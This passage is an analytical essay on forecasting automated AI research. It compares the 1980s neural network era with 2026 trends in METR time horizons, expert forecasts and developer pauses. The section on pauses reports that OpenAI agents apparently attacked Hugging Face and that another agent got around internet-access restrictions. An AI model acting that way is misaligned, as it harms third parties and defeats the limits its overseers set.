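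The record from 1986 to 2012 gives some support to each side. Researchers needed new ideas, and nobody could have predicted when they would come. But most of the ideas could be described briefly, and they came faster once researchers had enough computing to test them. Someone who thinks an important idea is missing in 2026 should therefore expect a shorter search than the one that followed 1986, because researchers now have vastly more computing and some help from AI, though that help is still modest. People supplied most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI staff cited in the iXBT article. In July METR tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the agents were cheaper than human researchers only for budgets up to about $3,300. The best agent achieved a speed-up of about 1.5%.

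A forecaster can allow for a missing idea without predicting when it will be found. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance of an automated AI researcher by the end of 2028 if no idea is missing and a 10% chance if one is, and considers the two cases equally likely. Their overall chance is 35%. Their median date might then fall well into the 2030s even though they consider 2028 the most likely year, so quoting either date alone would mislead.

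### How different is 2026 from 1988?

An obvious objection to the precedent is that neural networks now work in practice, whereas in the 1980s they were mostly a promise. The DARPA study found four applications in use. In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep those agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers may overstate the agents' value, since the choice was hypothetical and OpenAI sells the product, but nobody in 1988 would have given up 40% of their team to keep NETtalk.

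Paid use is good evidence that a method works, but worse evidence about when predicted advances will arrive. Expert systems were saving companies money in the late 1980s, shortly before their market collapsed. Their users were right about the value of the systems they had, but could have learned little from it about how much further the approach would go.

A more important difference is that there is now a measured trend. Sejnowski and Rosenberg plotted errors for one small task. METR has followed many models since 2019, with time horizons ranging from seconds to days, which provides the kind of growth rate the delay formula needs. Fast growth also means that an error in estimating the requirement shifts the forecast by less time. A thousandfold error shifts it by about twenty years when computing power doubles every two years, but by only three years when horizons double every 3.6 months.

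That advantage could disappear if growth slows, because the same mistake would again throw the forecast date off by more. It could also disappear because the requirement for human-level AI may not be a task length. Kwa and colleagues wrote that an AI with general human abilities would have an infinite horizon. No number of doublings reaches infinity, so the trend would have to become faster than exponential, or people would have to accept some finite length as good enough. Nobody knows what length, and the tasks that could reveal it are the ones METR finds hardest to measure. Forecasters are hardly better off than Moravec on this point. He could estimate when a computer would reach a given speed, and they can estimate when a model will reach a given horizon, but both have to guess whether that is enough for human-level AI.

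### Forecasts that were too slow

The history after the 1980s shows the risk of assuming that delays will continue, although people usually cite the 1980s as a warning against optimism. A forecaster who extrapolated from the two ImageNet contests before 2012, or from the previous twenty years of results, would have failed to predict AlexNet's success.

Some forecasters made a similar mistake on a smaller scale in 2026 by underestimating AI progress. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert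 on its panel is substantially underestimating progress.

That finding should move the panel's date of 2050 earlier, but it is hard to say by how much, because benchmarks mostly test the well-defined, checkable tasks on which AI has improved fastest. An expert could greatly underestimate next year's scores and still be right that lawyers, managers and scientists will be hard to match. The DARPA panels were too optimistic about hardware and too pessimistic about the method.

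Current models can also speed up AI progress in a way that 1980s networks could not. They write code for the experiments that improve their successors, so better models increase the supply of an input to further progress. NETtalk could not design a better chip or label a photograph. If METR is right about Anthropic, this feedback has already started. It will matter less if progress comes to depend on inputs that AI does little to increase, such as power stations and slow human judgments.

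### Dates that depend on decisions

Developers themselves caused some of the delays in 2026. In July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on internet access. The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI was pausing further training and tool use for its most capable models, and Reuters reported that it had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

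These pauses were short compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts. At the current rate, the horizon grows about 9% in two weeks, and by November OpenAI's staff were already discussing GPT-6.2 Astra. But at 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, so a year-long pause would shift the forecast date as much as a tenfold error in the required horizon. Developers might make up some of the lost growth afterwards if they kept buying chips and testing ideas on small models during the pause.

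A longer pause is under discussion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all leading developers to slow down together. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and gives its own forecast as the reason, so the forecast will turn out wrong if readers act on it.

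Lifland and colleagues' forecast is conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development. Their date of 2027 is close to the earliest feasible date, so an investor or government that wants the expected date has to account for how likely a slowdown is and how long it would last. The condition also makes the forecast hard to score, just as DARPA's smaller budget made the 1988 hardware projection hard to score.
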